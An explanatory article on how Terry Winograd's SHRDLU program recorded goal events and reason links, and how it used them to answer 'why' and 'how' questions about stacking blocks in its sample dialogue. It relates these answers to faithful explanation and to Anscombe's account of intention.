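# How SHRDLU remembered and explained its own actions

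## SHRDLU, its blocks world and its goals

SHRDLU is an early computer program for understanding English. Terry Winograd wrote it as a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970, according to the Online Archive of California's *Winograd (Terry Allen) Papers, 1963-2006*. A person typed commands and questions in ordinary English, and the program moved toy blocks in a simulated scene on a display screen and typed its replies. Many of the questions were about the blocks, but some were about what the program had done, such as when and why it had picked up a pyramid, or how it had built a stack. SHRDLU answered these from its event list, a store of selected goals it had already achieved.

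The project was about language. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971), the revised version of Winograd's dissertation, names three aims: to build a practical system that understands language, to understand better what language is, and, more broadly, to gain some insight into intelligence and how to put it into computers. Self-explanation, which was not one of these aims, came from the choice of what the system would talk about. Winograd wanted a robot that could discuss its plans as well as carry them out, and "Why did you clear off that block?" is a natural question for such a robot.

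In his 1973 chapter *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd pointed out that ordinary sentences take a lot of knowledge to understand. If Sam and Bill want to take some girls to the movies but "they" have no money, a reader knows that "they" means Sam and Bill, because whoever does the inviting usually pays. Nobody could give a program all the knowledge of this kind that people bring to a conversation, so Winograd picked a tiny world of toy blocks and gave the program the equivalent knowledge about that. There was no physical robot, and he did not write the program with any particular one in mind.

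Most of the evidence for what SHRDLU could do is a single sample dialogue of more than forty exchanges in the 1971 report. Command 17 tells the program to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid, and lines 27 to 31 are "why" questions that lead back to that command. (The 1973 chapter reprints the dialogue without two of the earlier exchanges, so the same questions have lower numbers there.) The dialogue was a demonstration, not a test. Winograd (1991) told Arthur Norberg in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* that he had worked through it carefully, line by line. SHRDLU had some chance of answering a question that wasn't in the dialogue, and a good chance if the question was close to one that was. This limited how widely SHRDLU could explain itself. The program's code is better evidence than the dialogue of whether a particular answer was true.

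### The scene

When the dialogue begins, a black table holds a white box, five blocks and three pyramids. A green pyramid sits on a small red cube, a red pyramid on a large green cube, and a second green cube on a large red block. A blue block stands by itself, and a blue pyramid is in the box. The robot has one hand, which can hold one object at a time. The hand picks up an object by moving over the centre of its top surface and switching on what Winograd calls a "magnet".

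This world is simpler than a real tabletop in many ways. Objects never rotate, and each one rests on exactly one other thing, whatever lies directly below its centre of gravity, so a block that bridges two others counts as having no support. Winograd also assumed that the robot has an eye, so the program starts with the size, shape, colour and position of every object. SHRDLU's wrong answers about its own past therefore could not come from misperceiving a block.

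The program stores facts about the scene as short lists in a database. The entry (#COLOR :BOX #WHITE) means that the box is white, and (#SUPPORT :B1 :B2) means that :B1 supports :B2. A colon marks the name of a particular object, while a number sign marks a property, a relation or an action. When a block moves, the program replaces the entry for its old position with one for its new position. These entries therefore describe only the current scene and don't record how it came about.

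### Goals, theorems and subgoals

Winograd used Micro-PLANNER to encode SHRDLU's knowledge of how to move things. He, Gerald Sussman and Eugene Charniak had built this cut-down version of Carl Hewitt's language PLANNER on top of the programming language LISP. Micro-PLANNER programs work by setting goals, which come from a person's request or from the program itself as it runs. Each goal is written as a pattern, such as (#PUTON :B1 :B7), the goal of putting :B1 on :B7. A theorem is a small program that achieves one kind of goal, often by setting further goals, called subgoals.

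PLANNER calls its routines for moving blocks "theorems", a word that better fits its other job, deduction. In Winograd's first example, the theorem is that to show X is fallible, one should show that X is human. Given the goal (FALLIBLE TURING), the theorem sets the subgoal (HUMAN TURING), finds that fact in the data base and succeeds. Moving a block follows the same pattern, with physical steps among the subgoals. In both cases PLANNER first looks for a stored fact that matches the goal. If it finds one, the goal is already met, and it calls a theorem only if it finds none.

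Winograd lists twelve kinds of goal for the blocks world. These eight do most of the work in the dialogue:

| Goal | What its theorem does |
|---|---|
| (#MOVEHAND (X Y Z)) | Plans a move of the hand, with anything it holds, to a given point |
| (#GRASP X) | Takes hold of X, after any moves needed to get at it |
| (#UNGRASP) | Lets go of the object in the hand; fails if nothing supports that object |
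| (#PUT W (X Y Z)) | Puts W at a given point; fails if the space is not empty |
| (#PUTON X Y) | Puts X on Y, moving other objects to make room if necessary |
| (#GET-RID-OF X) | Tries to put X on the table and, failing that, on anything else |
| (#CLEARTOP X) | Gets rid of everything that is on X |
| (#STACKUP (X Y ...)) | Stacks the objects on top of each other in order of size |

An English command can set most of these goals directly, but not #MOVEHAND, because the part of SHRDLU that interprets English cannot express exact coordinates.

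To show how the theorems fit together, Winograd follows one small action through them. The program has to grasp :B1, but the hand is already holding :B2. (In the opening scene of the dialogue those names belong to the small red cube and the green pyramid, which makes the example easier to picture.) The goal (#GRASP :B1) calls the theorem TC-GRASP, which checks that :B1 is something the hand can pick up and then checks what the hand is holding. Since it is holding :B2, TC-GRASP sets the subgoal (#GET-RID-OF :B2). The theorem for that goal, TC-GET-RID-OF, is very short in the simplified version that Winograd prints. It offers two options, and the program turns to the second only if the first fails. The first option reads:

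```
(THGOAL (#PUTON $?X :TABLE) (THUSE TC-PUTON))
```

THGOAL sets a subgoal, and THUSE names the theorem to use on it. The variable $?X stands for :B2 here. The program tries the first option first, which is to put :B2 on the table. The second option is the same except that another variable replaces :TABLE, which leaves open what to put the object on.

That goal, (#PUTON :B2 :TABLE), calls a theorem that uses the stored sizes and positions to find a large enough empty space, and then sets a #PUT goal for that exact spot. The theorem for #PUT calculates where the hand must go for the object to end up there, and sets a #MOVEHAND goal. Once the plan has the hand in position, #UNGRASP lets go of :B2. Only then does TC-GRASP turn to the rest of its own business, which is to make sure that nothing is on top of :B1 and to bring the hand to it. Leaving out the search for an empty space and a few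 checks, the goals form this tree:

- (#GRASP :B1)
  - (#GET-RID-OF :B2)
    - (#PUTON :B2 :TABLE)
      - (#PUT :B2 *an empty spot on the table*)
        - (#MOVEHAND *to that spot*)
        - (#UNGRASP)
  - (#CLEARTOP :B1)
  - (#MOVEHAND *to the top of :B1*)

Winograd calls this a subgoal tree, shortened here to "goal tree". The program adopted each goal in order to achieve the one above it. Reading upward from the line where the program set :B2 down on the table shows that it did so to get rid of :B2, so that it could grasp :B1. To see how it got rid of :B2, one can read downward from that goal.

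The tree can grow much deeper. If :B1 has something on top of it, (#CLEARTOP :B1) sets a #GET-RID-OF goal for that object, which leads to #PUTON and #PUT as before. This time the hand is not holding the object, so #PUT sets a #GRASP goal, and the program returns to the theorem where it began, now working on a different block. The first command of the dialogue, "pick up a big red block", requires something like this because a green cube is sitting on the block.

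### Backtracking, and planning before motion

TC-GET-RID-OF tries the table first, which may be a bad choice. PLANNER handles bad choices by backtracking. When a goal fails, it returns to the most recent point where it had a choice, undoes whatever it has done since, and tries the next option. Winograd illustrates this with a search for a fallible Greek. The data base contains the facts that Turing and Socrates are human and that Socrates is Greek. If PLANNER picks Turing first, it shows that he is fallible but fails to show that he is Greek. It then goes back to that choice, picks Socrates instead, and succeeds.

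The *Beginner's Guide to Micro-PLANNER* (1974), a handout for a Stanford class, explains that when the program backs up past a step that added a fact, it removes the fact, and when it backs up past a step that deleted a fact, it restores it. Dead ends are routine, and the handout prints a trace of a blocks problem in which several goals fail underneath a #PUT that eventually succeeds.

Suppose SHRDLU has planned to set an object on the table and later finds that the object is in the way of something else it must do. The failure returns to TC-GET-RID-OF, which tries its second option and puts the object somewhere else. If every option fails, the top-level goal fails too. This happens at command 12, when the person asks for a stack of two pyramids and SHRDLU tries, then replies "I CAN'T."

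This revising is harmless because nothing on the table has moved yet. A #MOVEHAND goal only adds a step to a plan. The finished plan is a list built from three elementary instructions, MOVETO, GRASP and UNGRASP, which drive the hand on the screen. Winograd states that the program plans the entire action, trying every means it has, before it moves anything. If a step blocks a later goal, backtracking erases the step from the plan, and the hand never performs it.

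SHRDLU's goals produced its movements, so by the time the hand set down the green pyramid, the program had already set the goal that the movement served. To answer a "why" question, SHRDLU therefore did not need to infer a purpose from its movements, though it still had to keep some record of its goals.

### Faithful explanation, plausible explanation and justification

An answer to "why did you do that?" can be judged by its plausibility and by its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the result, so an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction for neural networks that process language, whose workings are hard to read, but it applies to any system that gives reasons. A justification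 gives grounds for thinking that a rule or method is a good one, rather than just reporting that somebody used it.

A cook salts the pasta water only because the recipe tells her to, and a guest asks her why. "The recipe says to" is a faithful explanation. "It makes the water boil faster" is plausible, and many guests would accept it, but it is false and was not her reason. "Pasta takes up salt as it cooks, so it tastes seasoned all the way through" is a justification. It defends the recipe, but it was not her reason either.

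SHRDLU's TC-GET-RID-OF theorem tries the table before anything else. Winograd explains in his report that setting a thing on the table is the easiest way to get rid of it, but the theorem itself contains only the order in which to try things. A program built from such theorems could accurately report that it put a block on the table to get rid of it, yet be unable to explain why the table was a sensible place to try first.

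Confusing the first two kinds can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging how good it seems, because such judgments measure plausibility. They add that people who understood the system well enough to check would not need the explanation.

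The last step of that argument is weaker for SHRDLU, because a person can read the theorems, work out which goals a command would set, and compare them with the answers. This is hardly possible with a large neural network. The answers in the dialogue sound sensible, but that is no evidence that they are faithful. A readable program is not enough either, since Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a system "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. They also prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than as all or nothing, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. The goal tree for a single grasp has eight lines, and an answer that mentions one of them can be true and still leave out the other seven.

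Winograd wrote in his abstract that SHRDLU, besides knowing the properties of toy objects, "has a simple model of its own mentality." This strong claim is worth checking against the code, though how much self-knowledge it amounts to is open to dispute.

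## What SHRDLU recorded while building a stack

At line 17, the user tells SHRDLU to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. SHRDLU builds the stack and replies "OK." The user starts asking "why" ten lines later, after two more commands and several questions about other things. PLANNER keeps track of the goal tree while a command is running, because it may have to back up, but it doesn't need that record afterward. To explain its reasons at line 27, SHRDLU therefore had to store them at line 17.

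The small red cube, :B1, still had the green pyramid, :B2, on it, but SHRDLU had moved a large green cube, :B7, off the large red block, :B6, to carry out the first command of the dialogue. The programmer milesd's *SHRDLU*, a port of the program to a newer dialect of LISP, includes the output from a run of that command. The hand moves to (100 340 500), grasps :B7, and releases it at (600 1100 200). Winograd's listing of the opening scene puts the lower front left corner of :B7 at (0 240 300). These coordinates fit a cube 200 units on a side, which the hand grasps at the center of its top and sets down on the table.

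At command 17, :B7 was free. Winograd notes that the program chose the green cube with nothing on it, so the finished stack had :B6 at the bottom, :B7 in the middle and :B1 on top.

### MEMORY and MEMOREND

SHRDLU's record of its goals depends on two LISP functions, MEMORY and MEMOREND. Winograd put a call to MEMORY near the beginning of each theorem whose goals he wanted on record, and a call to MEMOREND at the end. The shortest example he prints is the theorem for picking something up:

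```
(DEFTHEOREM TC-PICKUP
  (THCONSE (X (WHY (EV)) EV)
    (#PICKUP $?X)
    (MEMORY)
    (THGOAL (#GRASP $?X) (THUSE TC-GRASP))
    (THGOAL (#RAISEHAND) (THNODB) (THUSE TC-RAISEHAND))
    (MEMOREND (#PICKUP $?EV $?X))))
```

Suppose a person tells SHRDLU to pick up :B7. The second line of the theorem names its variables, and the third gives the kind of goal it achieves, with $?X now standing for :B7. MEMORY notes the time on SHRDLU's clock as the start of the event, and makes this goal the reason for any subgoals that follow. There are two, to grasp :B7 and to raise the hand. (THNODB tells PLANNER to call the theorem without first looking for a stored fact.)

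If both subgoals succeed, MEMOREND creates the event. It inserts a name such as E2 into the original goal and puts the result, (#PICKUP E2 :B7), in the database. It also stores a starting time, an ending time and a reason on E2's property list, which is LISP's standard way of attaching labelled values to a name. Other theorems record events in the same form. Winograd's example for #PUTON is (#PUTON E1 :B1 :B2), the event of putting :B1 on :B2.

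Because an event closely resembles the goal it came from, SHRDLU can search for it in the ordinary way. The pattern (#PICKUP :B7) is a command to pick up :B7. To check whether it has already done so, the program looks for a stored fact of the form (#PICKUP X :B7), leaving X open. If it finds one, X becomes the name of the event, which the program can use to look up the times and the reason. Winograd thought this was enough to answer most questions about the past.

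SHRDLU's "why" answers depend on the reason link. Winograd describes the reason as the event "nearest up in the subgoal tree" that the program is remembering. He doesn't explain how the code finds that event, but the variable list of TC-PICKUP gives a good idea. The entry (WHY (EV)) appears to set WHY to the event that was current when the theorem was called, and the last entry then gives the theorem its own EV. When TC-PICKUP sets a subgoal, a theorem below it can take that new EV as its WHY. A theorem that doesn't keep a record leaves EV unchanged, so any theorem further down still gets the nearest remembered goal above it.

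This leaves levels out of the recorded goal tree. If #PUTON sets #PUT as a goal, #PUT sets #GRASP, and #GRASP sets #CLEARTOP, but only #PUTON and #CLEARTOP keep records, then the event for #CLEARTOP points directly to the one for #PUTON, and the two levels between them are missing. The link is still accurate, because the program did clear the block in order to put it somewhere, but nobody could recover the missing steps from the events alone.

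A subgoal finishes before the goal above it does, so the subgoal's event has to store the name of the higher goal's event before that event exists. Winograd describes MEMOREND as creating the event, but the program must have chosen its name earlier, presumably when it called MEMORY.

The chain of reasons ends at a goal set by the part of SHRDLU that interprets English. No event is above that goal, so the program stores a special symbol as the reason. Winograd says the symbol means "because you asked me to", and SHRDLU's answer at line 31 uses the same words.

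*Processing SHRDLU demo sentence "Why?" with NLI-GO* (Van Bergen, 2022) describes rebuilding the dialogue in a modern program, which stores a start time, an end time and a "parent event" for each action. Van Bergen points out that an ordinary relational database could store the same information, as long as the application inserts the entries itself. His program stores an event for every pick-up, even one made during another action, whereas SHRDLU usually has to infer such pick-ups afterwards.

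### The clock and the log of positions

SHRDLU's clock starts at 0 and advances by one each time a motion occurs, so it doesn't advance between commands, however long the person waits. This is enough for SHRDLU to handle words like "before" and "while", which depend on the order of its actions rather than their duration.

Read literally, this description conflicts with Winograd's account of planning. SHRDLU plans a whole command before it moves anything, and the theorems call MEMORY and MEMOREND during planning. If the clock advanced only when the hand moved on the screen, every event in command 17 would start and end at the same moment. Winograd doesn't discuss this, but the clock presumably advances whenever a theorem adds a motion to the plan.

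The times can't replace the reason links. While SHRDLU was stacking the blocks, it put :B7 on :B6 and then got rid of the green pyramid. Both events fall within the time of the #STACKUP event. The times don't show that SHRDLU moved the pyramid because of the red cube underneath it, or that putting :B7 on :B6 had nothing to do with the pyramid, so a program that guessed reasons from timing alone could easily get them wrong.

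Besides its memory of events, which holds goals, SHRDLU keeps a log of object positions. Each time an object moves, the program records its name and new location, so it can work out where any object was at any earlier time. Winograd saw no need to store past spatial relations as well. To find out whether :B1 was on :B2 at some time in the past, SHRDLU uses TCT-ON, a version of the theorem for #ON that takes a time as well as two objects. Similar theorems find an object's past location and whether its top was clear.

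SHRDLU uses both memories to answer the question at line 34, where the person asks what the red cube supported before SHRDLU started to clean it off. It gets the time from the #CLEARTOP event and the positions from the log, and correctly answers that the cube supported the green pyramid. At line 35 the person says that there were five blocks to the left of the box "then", and SHRDLU replies that there were only four. It names the red cube, two large green cubes and a large red block. The scene had five blocks in all, but SHRDLU had already put the blue one in the box at command 3.

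Line 34 also shows that SHRDLU needed more than a list of moves. It first touched the green pyramid during command 17 (lines 25 and 26), so the list contained no earlier move showing where the pyramid had been. The move itself replaced the pyramid's old position in the main database. SHRDLU must therefore have kept the starting positions too, either at the start of the log or somewhere else.

### What Winograd chose to keep

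Winograd says that SHRDLU remembers larger goals such as #PUTON and #STACKUP but not detailed steps such as #MOVEHAND. He made this choice when he wrote the theorems. Only theorems that contain the calls to MEMORY and MEMOREND produce events, and they do so every time they succeed.

A trace in the *Beginner's Guide to Micro-PLANNER* shows roughly how much SHRDLU's record leaves out. The goal in the trace is to clear the top of :B1 when :B2 is on it, the same small job that command 17 requires. Micro-PLANNER tries 25 goals, the last of which is labeled G31 because the trace numbers them in octal. Eight of them fail, and many are just checks, such as whether the hand is already holding something or what supports :B2. SHRDLU would have stored events for the original #CLEARTOP goal, for the #GET-RID-OF goal under it, and probably for letting go of :B2 at the end. Its own version of #GET-RID-OF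 would add a fourth event because it goes through #PUTON, while the guide's theorems go straight to #PUT.

The trace contains two more #CLEARTOP goals, both for the top of :B2. The database already recorded that :B2 was clear, so no theorem ran, and SHRDLU would have stored no event for either goal. The event list therefore leaves out goals that were already met.

Winograd doesn't give a reason for the selection where he describes it, but storage was probably one. A conversation like the sample dialogue needed about 12,000 words of computer memory on top of the program, and he warns that longer dialogues or more complex actions would need more. When discussing spatial relations, he also explains that he had to decide which facts were useful enough to store and which SHRDLU could recompute when needed. Pick-ups fit this pattern. SHRDLU remembers a #PICKUP when a person asks for one directly,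 but when it moves an object for some other purpose, its theorems use #GRASP instead. It can still work out later that it must have picked the object up, because it put the object somewhere.

Recording #MOVEHAND goals would also have added little, because each goal is a set of coordinates, which SHRDLU can't express in English. A person who asks why the robot moved a block probably doesn't want to know that its hand was moving to (555 501 100).

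The record doesn't always match the goal, though. SHRDLU has two theorems for finding a space. The first looks for an empty spot, and if there isn't one, the second, TC-MAKESPACE, gets rid of objects until there is. In the code Winograd prints for TC-MAKESPACE, the call to MEMOREND records the event as #MAKESPACE, not #FINDSPACE. The theorem always gets rid of at least one object before it looks for a space again, so a #MAKESPACE event means that SHRDLU cleared something away.

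### The events of command 17

The table below reconstructs what SHRDLU would have stored while building the stack. The event numbers follow the order the program set the goals and start from E1 for convenience. In the real session, earlier commands would have used some of the lower numbers.

| Event | Type | Objects | Reason link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | #STACKUP | :B1, :B6, :B7 | The user asked | Dialogue, lines 30 and 31 |
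| E2 | #PUTON | :B6 on :TABLE | E1 | Dialogue, line 32 |
| E3 | #UNGRASP | :B6 | E1 | Dialogue, line 32 |
| E4 | #PUTON | :B7 on :B6 | E1 | Dialogue, line 32 |
| E5 | #UNGRASP | :B7 | E1 | Dialogue, line 32 |
| E6 | #PUTON | :B1 on :B7 | E1 | Dialogue, lines 30 and 32 |
| E7 | #CLEARTOP | :B1 | E6 | Dialogue, lines 28 and 29 |
| E8 | #GET-RID-OF | :B2 | E7 | Dialogue, lines 27 and 28 |
| E9 | #PUTON | :B2 on :TABLE | E8 | Derived from the theorems |
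| E10 | #UNGRASP | :B2 | E9, or possibly E8 | Derived from the theorems |
| E11 | #UNGRASP | :B1 | E1 | Dialogue, line 32 |

The dialogue confirms nine of the eleven rows, meaning that SHRDLU mentions the action and connects it to the right goal. SHRDLU answers the "why" questions by following the reason links upward from E8. At line 32 the person asks how it built the stack, and SHRDLU lists the six steps directly under E1.

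E9 is a fairly safe guess because Winograd writes that the system remembers every #PUTON it does, and TC-GET-RID-OF works by setting a #PUTON goal. That program tries the table first, and nothing suggests the table was full, but the dialogue doesn't show where the green pyramid went. E10 is less certain because it depends on the assumption that if SHRDLU recorded letting go of the three blocks, it also recorded letting go of the pyramid.

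The #UNGRASP rows show that the simplified theorems in Winograd's report can't be exactly the ones that produced the dialogue. In those theorems, #PUTON calls #PUT, which lets go of the object, so the reason for letting go of :B7 should be E4, the goal of putting it on :B6. But SHRDLU's answer at line 32 lists putting the cube down and letting go of it as separate steps on the same level, and Winograd comments that these are the top-level subgoals. Perhaps the full theorem for #STACKUP, which he doesn't print, included its own step for letting go of each block.

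There is a similar question about E7. In the simplified theorems, #GRASP sets the #CLEARTOP goal, so if SHRDLU had recorded #GRASP, it would have said at line 29 that it cleared off the red cube to grasp it. It actually said it did so to put the cube on a large green cube. Either #GRASP left no event, or the full version of #PUTON cleared the cube before SHRDLU tried to grasp it. The reason link is the same in both cases.

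Line 33 provides a check on the table. The person asks how many objects SHRDLU touched while building the stack, and the answer is four. The table also has four movable objects, :B1, :B2, :B6 and :B7. This match matters most for E2, because Winograd's comment on command 17 begins with the green cube going onto the large red block and doesn't mention that the red block moved. The count comes to four only if the red block moved, or at least if SHRDLU recorded that it did.

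The table does not record the choice that the command offered. E1 lists three particular objects, but it doesn't show that SHRDLU could have used a pyramid instead of a green cube, or that there was another green cube with a pyramid on it. Winograd notes at line 31 that SHRDLU records what it did and not how the person worded the request.

The whole reconstruction assumes that the dialogue took place in a single session, which may be wrong. In a mailing-list thread, *SHRDLU Source Code?* (Jones, 2024), the programmer Eric Swenson passes on what Winograd told him about the scripted demonstration of the dialogue. All of the exchanges had gone through SHRDLU, but Winograd may have put the script together from several sessions and fixed bugs in between. If so, the event lists behind lines 27 and 32 may have been different. The answers agree closely enough that this probably makes no difference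 to the table.

### Abandoned attempts

SHRDLU often tries something while planning and then abandons it. If such an attempt stayed on the event list, the program could later report an action that the hand never performed. Whether this could happen depends on how far the attempt got.

A theorem that fails partway through never reaches MEMOREND, so it leaves no finished event. The harder case is a theorem that succeeds and records its event, but later turns out to have been a mistake. If PLANNER backs up because the green pyramid is in the way of a later step, what happens to E9, which MEMOREND has already stored?

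When PLANNER backs up, part of the event's record certainly disappears. The description (#PUTON E9 :B2 :TABLE) is a fact in PLANNER's database, and backing up removes any fact that PLANNER has added since the choice. It is less clear whether the event's times and reason disappear too, because they are on a LISP property list. A manual for Micro-PLANNER by BGB (1974) lists four places where a program can keep information: PLANNER's variables, PLANNER's database of facts, LISP's variables, and LISP's property lists. The *Beginner's Guide* states broadly that backing up undoes everything, but the operations it names are all PLANNER's.

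Winograd prints only one piece of code that adds to the event list, the theorem that infers pick-ups. It stores the event's description with a PLANNER operation, but uses plain LISP operations to record its times and reason and to add it to EVENTLIST. If MEMOREND worked the same way, an abandoned #PUTON might leave a name on the event list with times and a reason but no description.

An event left on the list without its description would probably do little harm. The theorem for pick-ups goes through the event list, checking each event's type and time and then looking for its description in the database. It would find no description for this event, so SHRDLU would not infer a pick-up from it. But SHRDLU might make fewer checks when it uses the list to answer other questions.

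The dialogue offers one clue about whether failed attempts left events in SHRDLU's memory. At command 12, SHRDLU tries to stack up two pyramids and fails. At line 25, the person asks whether it had touched any pyramid before it put the green one on the little cube. SHRDLU names only the green one, which it had moved during command 17. It tends to list everything it finds when it answers such questions, so if an event had been left over from command 12, the answer could well have included a second pyramid. But the theorem for #STACKUP may have rejected the pyramids before it set any subgoals, in which case the attempt created no events to leave over.

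The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Winograd's report doesn't print the code for MEMORY or MEMOREND, and it leaves out the auxiliary LISP functions, which he offered to send on request. MIT CSAIL lists the surviving program files, and one called blockl is a likely place for both, judging by its name. Even that file might not show what happened in the version that produced the dialogue. The surviving sources date from 1974, and in the thread that Jones started, Swenson reports that Winograd recalled the dialogue coming before a complete rewrite in 1971 or 1972.

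## Five "why" questions about one green pyramid

By line 27, SHRDLU has told the user that it touched the green pyramid, and that it picked the pyramid up while it was stacking the two red blocks and a green cube. The user types "why?" and then asks four more "why" questions, which lead step by step back to command 17. Winograd's procedure for answering them is short:

1. Work out which event the question refers to.
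2. Look up the reason link stored with that event.
3. If the link leads to another event, describe that event in English as the purpose.
4. If there is only the special symbol for a user's command, reply "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO."

The table applies these steps to lines 27 to 31, using the event numbers from the reconstruction of command 17.

| Line | Event in question | Where the reason link leads | SHRDLU's reply |
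|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Picking up :B2 | E8, getting rid of :B2 | TO GET RID OF IT |
| 28 | E8 | E7, clearing the top of :B1 | TO CLEAN OFF THE RED CUBE |
| 29 | E7 | E6, putting :B1 on :B7 | TO PUT IT ON A LARGE GREEN CUBE |
| 30 | E6 | E1, stacking up :B1, :B6 and :B7 | TO STACK UP, followed by the names of the three objects |
| 31 | E1 | The symbol for a user's command | BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO |

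The pick-up at line 27 has no number because it is an inferred event, which SHRDLU creates only when a question needs it.

Each "why" question moves up one link, so the user decides how much explanation to get by asking again or stopping. For "when" questions, SHRDLU instead goes straight to the top goal, which is why line 26 already mentions the stack. Lines 26 and 30 list the same three objects in the same order, as they should if both answers describe E1.

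### What "why?" and "that" refer to

Working out which event the user means is harder than looking up a reason link, especially at line 27, where the question is a single word. Winograd comments only that the system remembers the immediately preceding sentences. In those sentences, the user asked about picking up the pyramid and SHRDLU mentioned stacking the blocks, so the question could refer to either event. SHRDLU evidently chose the one in the user's question. If it had chosen the stacking, it would have replied "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO", and the chain would have ended after one question.

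At lines 28, 30 and 31 the user asks "why did you do that?" Under Winograd's rule, "that" means the last event either side mentioned, while "it" means the last event the user mentioned. Suppose a user asks why SHRDLU picked up a ball, and SHRDLU answers that it did so to build a stack. "How did you do it?" is then about picking up the ball, and "How did you do that?" is about building the stack.

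This rule lets the user move up the goal tree without naming any goals. At line 28, "that" refers to getting rid of the pyramid, because SHRDLU has just mentioned that action. If the user had typed "why did you do it?" instead, "it" would have referred to picking up the pyramid, and SHRDLU would have repeated its previous answer.

In line 29, however, the user asks "why did you clear off that cube?" Here "that" refers to an object, the red cube from the last answer, so SHRDLU has to find the event from its description. SHRDLU had said "clean off", so it must treat the two verbs as names for the same kind of event, #CLEARTOP.

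### Putting the reason into English

Once SHRDLU has found the higher goal, it has to turn a list such as (#PUTON E6 :B1 :B7) into a phrase. Winograd gave each type of event its own small program for this. The one for #PUTON is a single line:

```
(APPEND (VBFIX (QUOTE PUT)) OBJ1 (QUOTE (ON)) OBJ2)
```

APPEND is the LISP function that joins lists end to end. VBFIX puts the verb in the infinitive for "why" questions and in the "-ing" form for "how" questions, and makes spelling changes such as doubling the "t" in "putting". OBJ1 and OBJ2 hold the English names of the two objects. At line 29 the four parts are "to put", "it", "on" and "a large green cube".

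The word order in these phrases also depends on whether the object is a pronoun. SHRDLU can say "to pick up the small blue pyramid" but has to say "to pick it up", so Winograd added a check for this.

Another set of programs names the objects. For a block, SHRDLU starts with the noun, using "cube" if all the sides are equal, and adds the color and size as needed. According to Winograd, it checks at each stage whether the description fits only one object, and if so it puts "the" in front and stops. The scene has only one red cube, so :B1 is "the red cube", but it has two large green cubes, so :B7 is "a large green cube". SHRDLU doesn't follow this rule perfectly in the dialogue, where it calls :B6 "a large red block" although no other large block is red, perhaps because the program didn't check again after adding the size.

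SHRDLU can describe objects more specifically. When the user asks at line 18 which cube is sitting on the table, it identifies the other green cube as the one that supports the red pyramid. Its "why" answers leave out such details, so line 29 alone doesn't show which green cube it refers to.

SHRDLU also has rules for when to say "it", and two of them explain the pronouns in these answers. One applies when the user called the object "it" in the previous question and the current question contains no "it". The user had asked "when did you pick it up?" at line 26, so SHRDLU still calls the pyramid "it" at line 27. The other rule applies when the previous answer named only one object and the current answer hasn't named anything yet. Line 28 named only the red cube, so SHRDLU calls the cube "it" at line 29. That answer names two objects, and at line 30 SHRDLU says "the red cube" again.

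Van Bergen rebuilt this exchange in 2022 and found that handling a bare "why?" takes a lot of work. His program, NLI-GO, has a grammar rule for the word that copies a verb phrase from the previous sentence into the new one, which gives "Why did you pick it up?" The copied "it" has to keep its original meaning, but an early version of the program interpreted the pronoun again and matched it to SHRDLU.

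Finding the reason was simple, because the program only had to follow a link from one action to its parent, but wording the reply also caused trouble. NLI-GO first answered "To get rid of the green pyramid", which is true but sounds odd when the user has just called the pyramid "it". To fix this, van Bergen used centering theory, which describes how attention stays on one object from sentence to sentence in a conversation. The single question took him four months. He had to rewrite parts of the program, which broke several exchanges that had worked before, and he still didn't consider the result robust.

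### The steps that the answers skip

Winograd's printed theorems can be used to fill in the goals between the stack and the pyramid. The theorem for #STACKUP isn't among them, so the top of this tree comes from the dialogue:

- (#STACKUP (:B1 :B6 :B7)): line 30
  - (#PUTON :B1 :B7): line 29
    - (#PUT :B1 *a spot on top of :B7*): skipped
      - (#GRASP :B1): skipped
        - (#CLEARTOP :B1): line 28
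          - (#GET-RID-OF :B2): line 27
            - (#PUTON :B2 :TABLE): skipped
              - (#PUT :B2 *a spot on the table*): skipped
                - (#GRASP :B2): the pick-up that the user asks about

The answers include four of these nine goals and leave out four. Most of the omitted goals would add little to the explanation. For example, SHRDLU put the pyramid on the table to get rid of it, and put it at a certain spot in order to put it on the table.

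The missing #GRASP goal for the red cube matters more, because TC-GRASP is the only theorem in this chain that sets a #CLEARTOP goal. It does so because the hand grasps an object by the center of its top surface. #PUTON and #PUT don't require the object SHRDLU is moving to have a clear top. The red cube went on top of the stack, so a robot that gripped blocks by their sides could have left the pyramid where it was.

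The answer at line 29 is true, but it doesn't explain why the pyramid was a problem. The user might wrongly guess that the pyramid would have fallen off, or that the finished stack needed a flat top. Asking "why?" again doesn't help, because the next answer is about the whole stack and skips the step in between.

### Anscombe's series of "why?" questions

Winograd writes at line 27 that keeping parts of the goal tree gives the system "some understanding of its own motives." The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had used a similar series of questions in *Intention* (1957) to work out what makes an action intentional. In her account, an action is intentional if the question "why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting.

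In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping poisoned water into the tank that supplies a house. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is working the pump. If we keep asking why, we learn that he is working the pump to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there. Anscombe argues that these are four descriptions of one action. Each description takes in more of the circumstances, because moving an arm amounts to poisoning people only if there is a pump, a tank and some poison. Further "why" questions can lead to aims beyond anything he is doing now, such as getting better people into power.

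SHRDLU's answers go in the same direction, and the last purpose also explains the earlier steps. SHRDLU could truthfully have said that it picked up the pyramid "to stack up the blocks", just as the man at the pump could have answered any of the earlier questions with "to poison them".

The comparison works best for the first two answers. The green pyramid was the only thing on the red cube, so moving it to the table both got rid of it and cleared off the cube. These are two descriptions of one action, which began when SHRDLU picked up the pyramid. The comparison is weaker at line 29, because SHRDLU put the cube on the stack later, in a separate movement, and clearing the cube only prepared for that. At line 30 the relation changes again, because putting the cube in place was the last part of building the stack.

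One action can thus be the same as another described more broadly, a preparation for it, or a part of it. SHRDLU stores the same kind of reason link in all three cases and answers with an infinitive each time. Its record shows that one goal served another, but not how.

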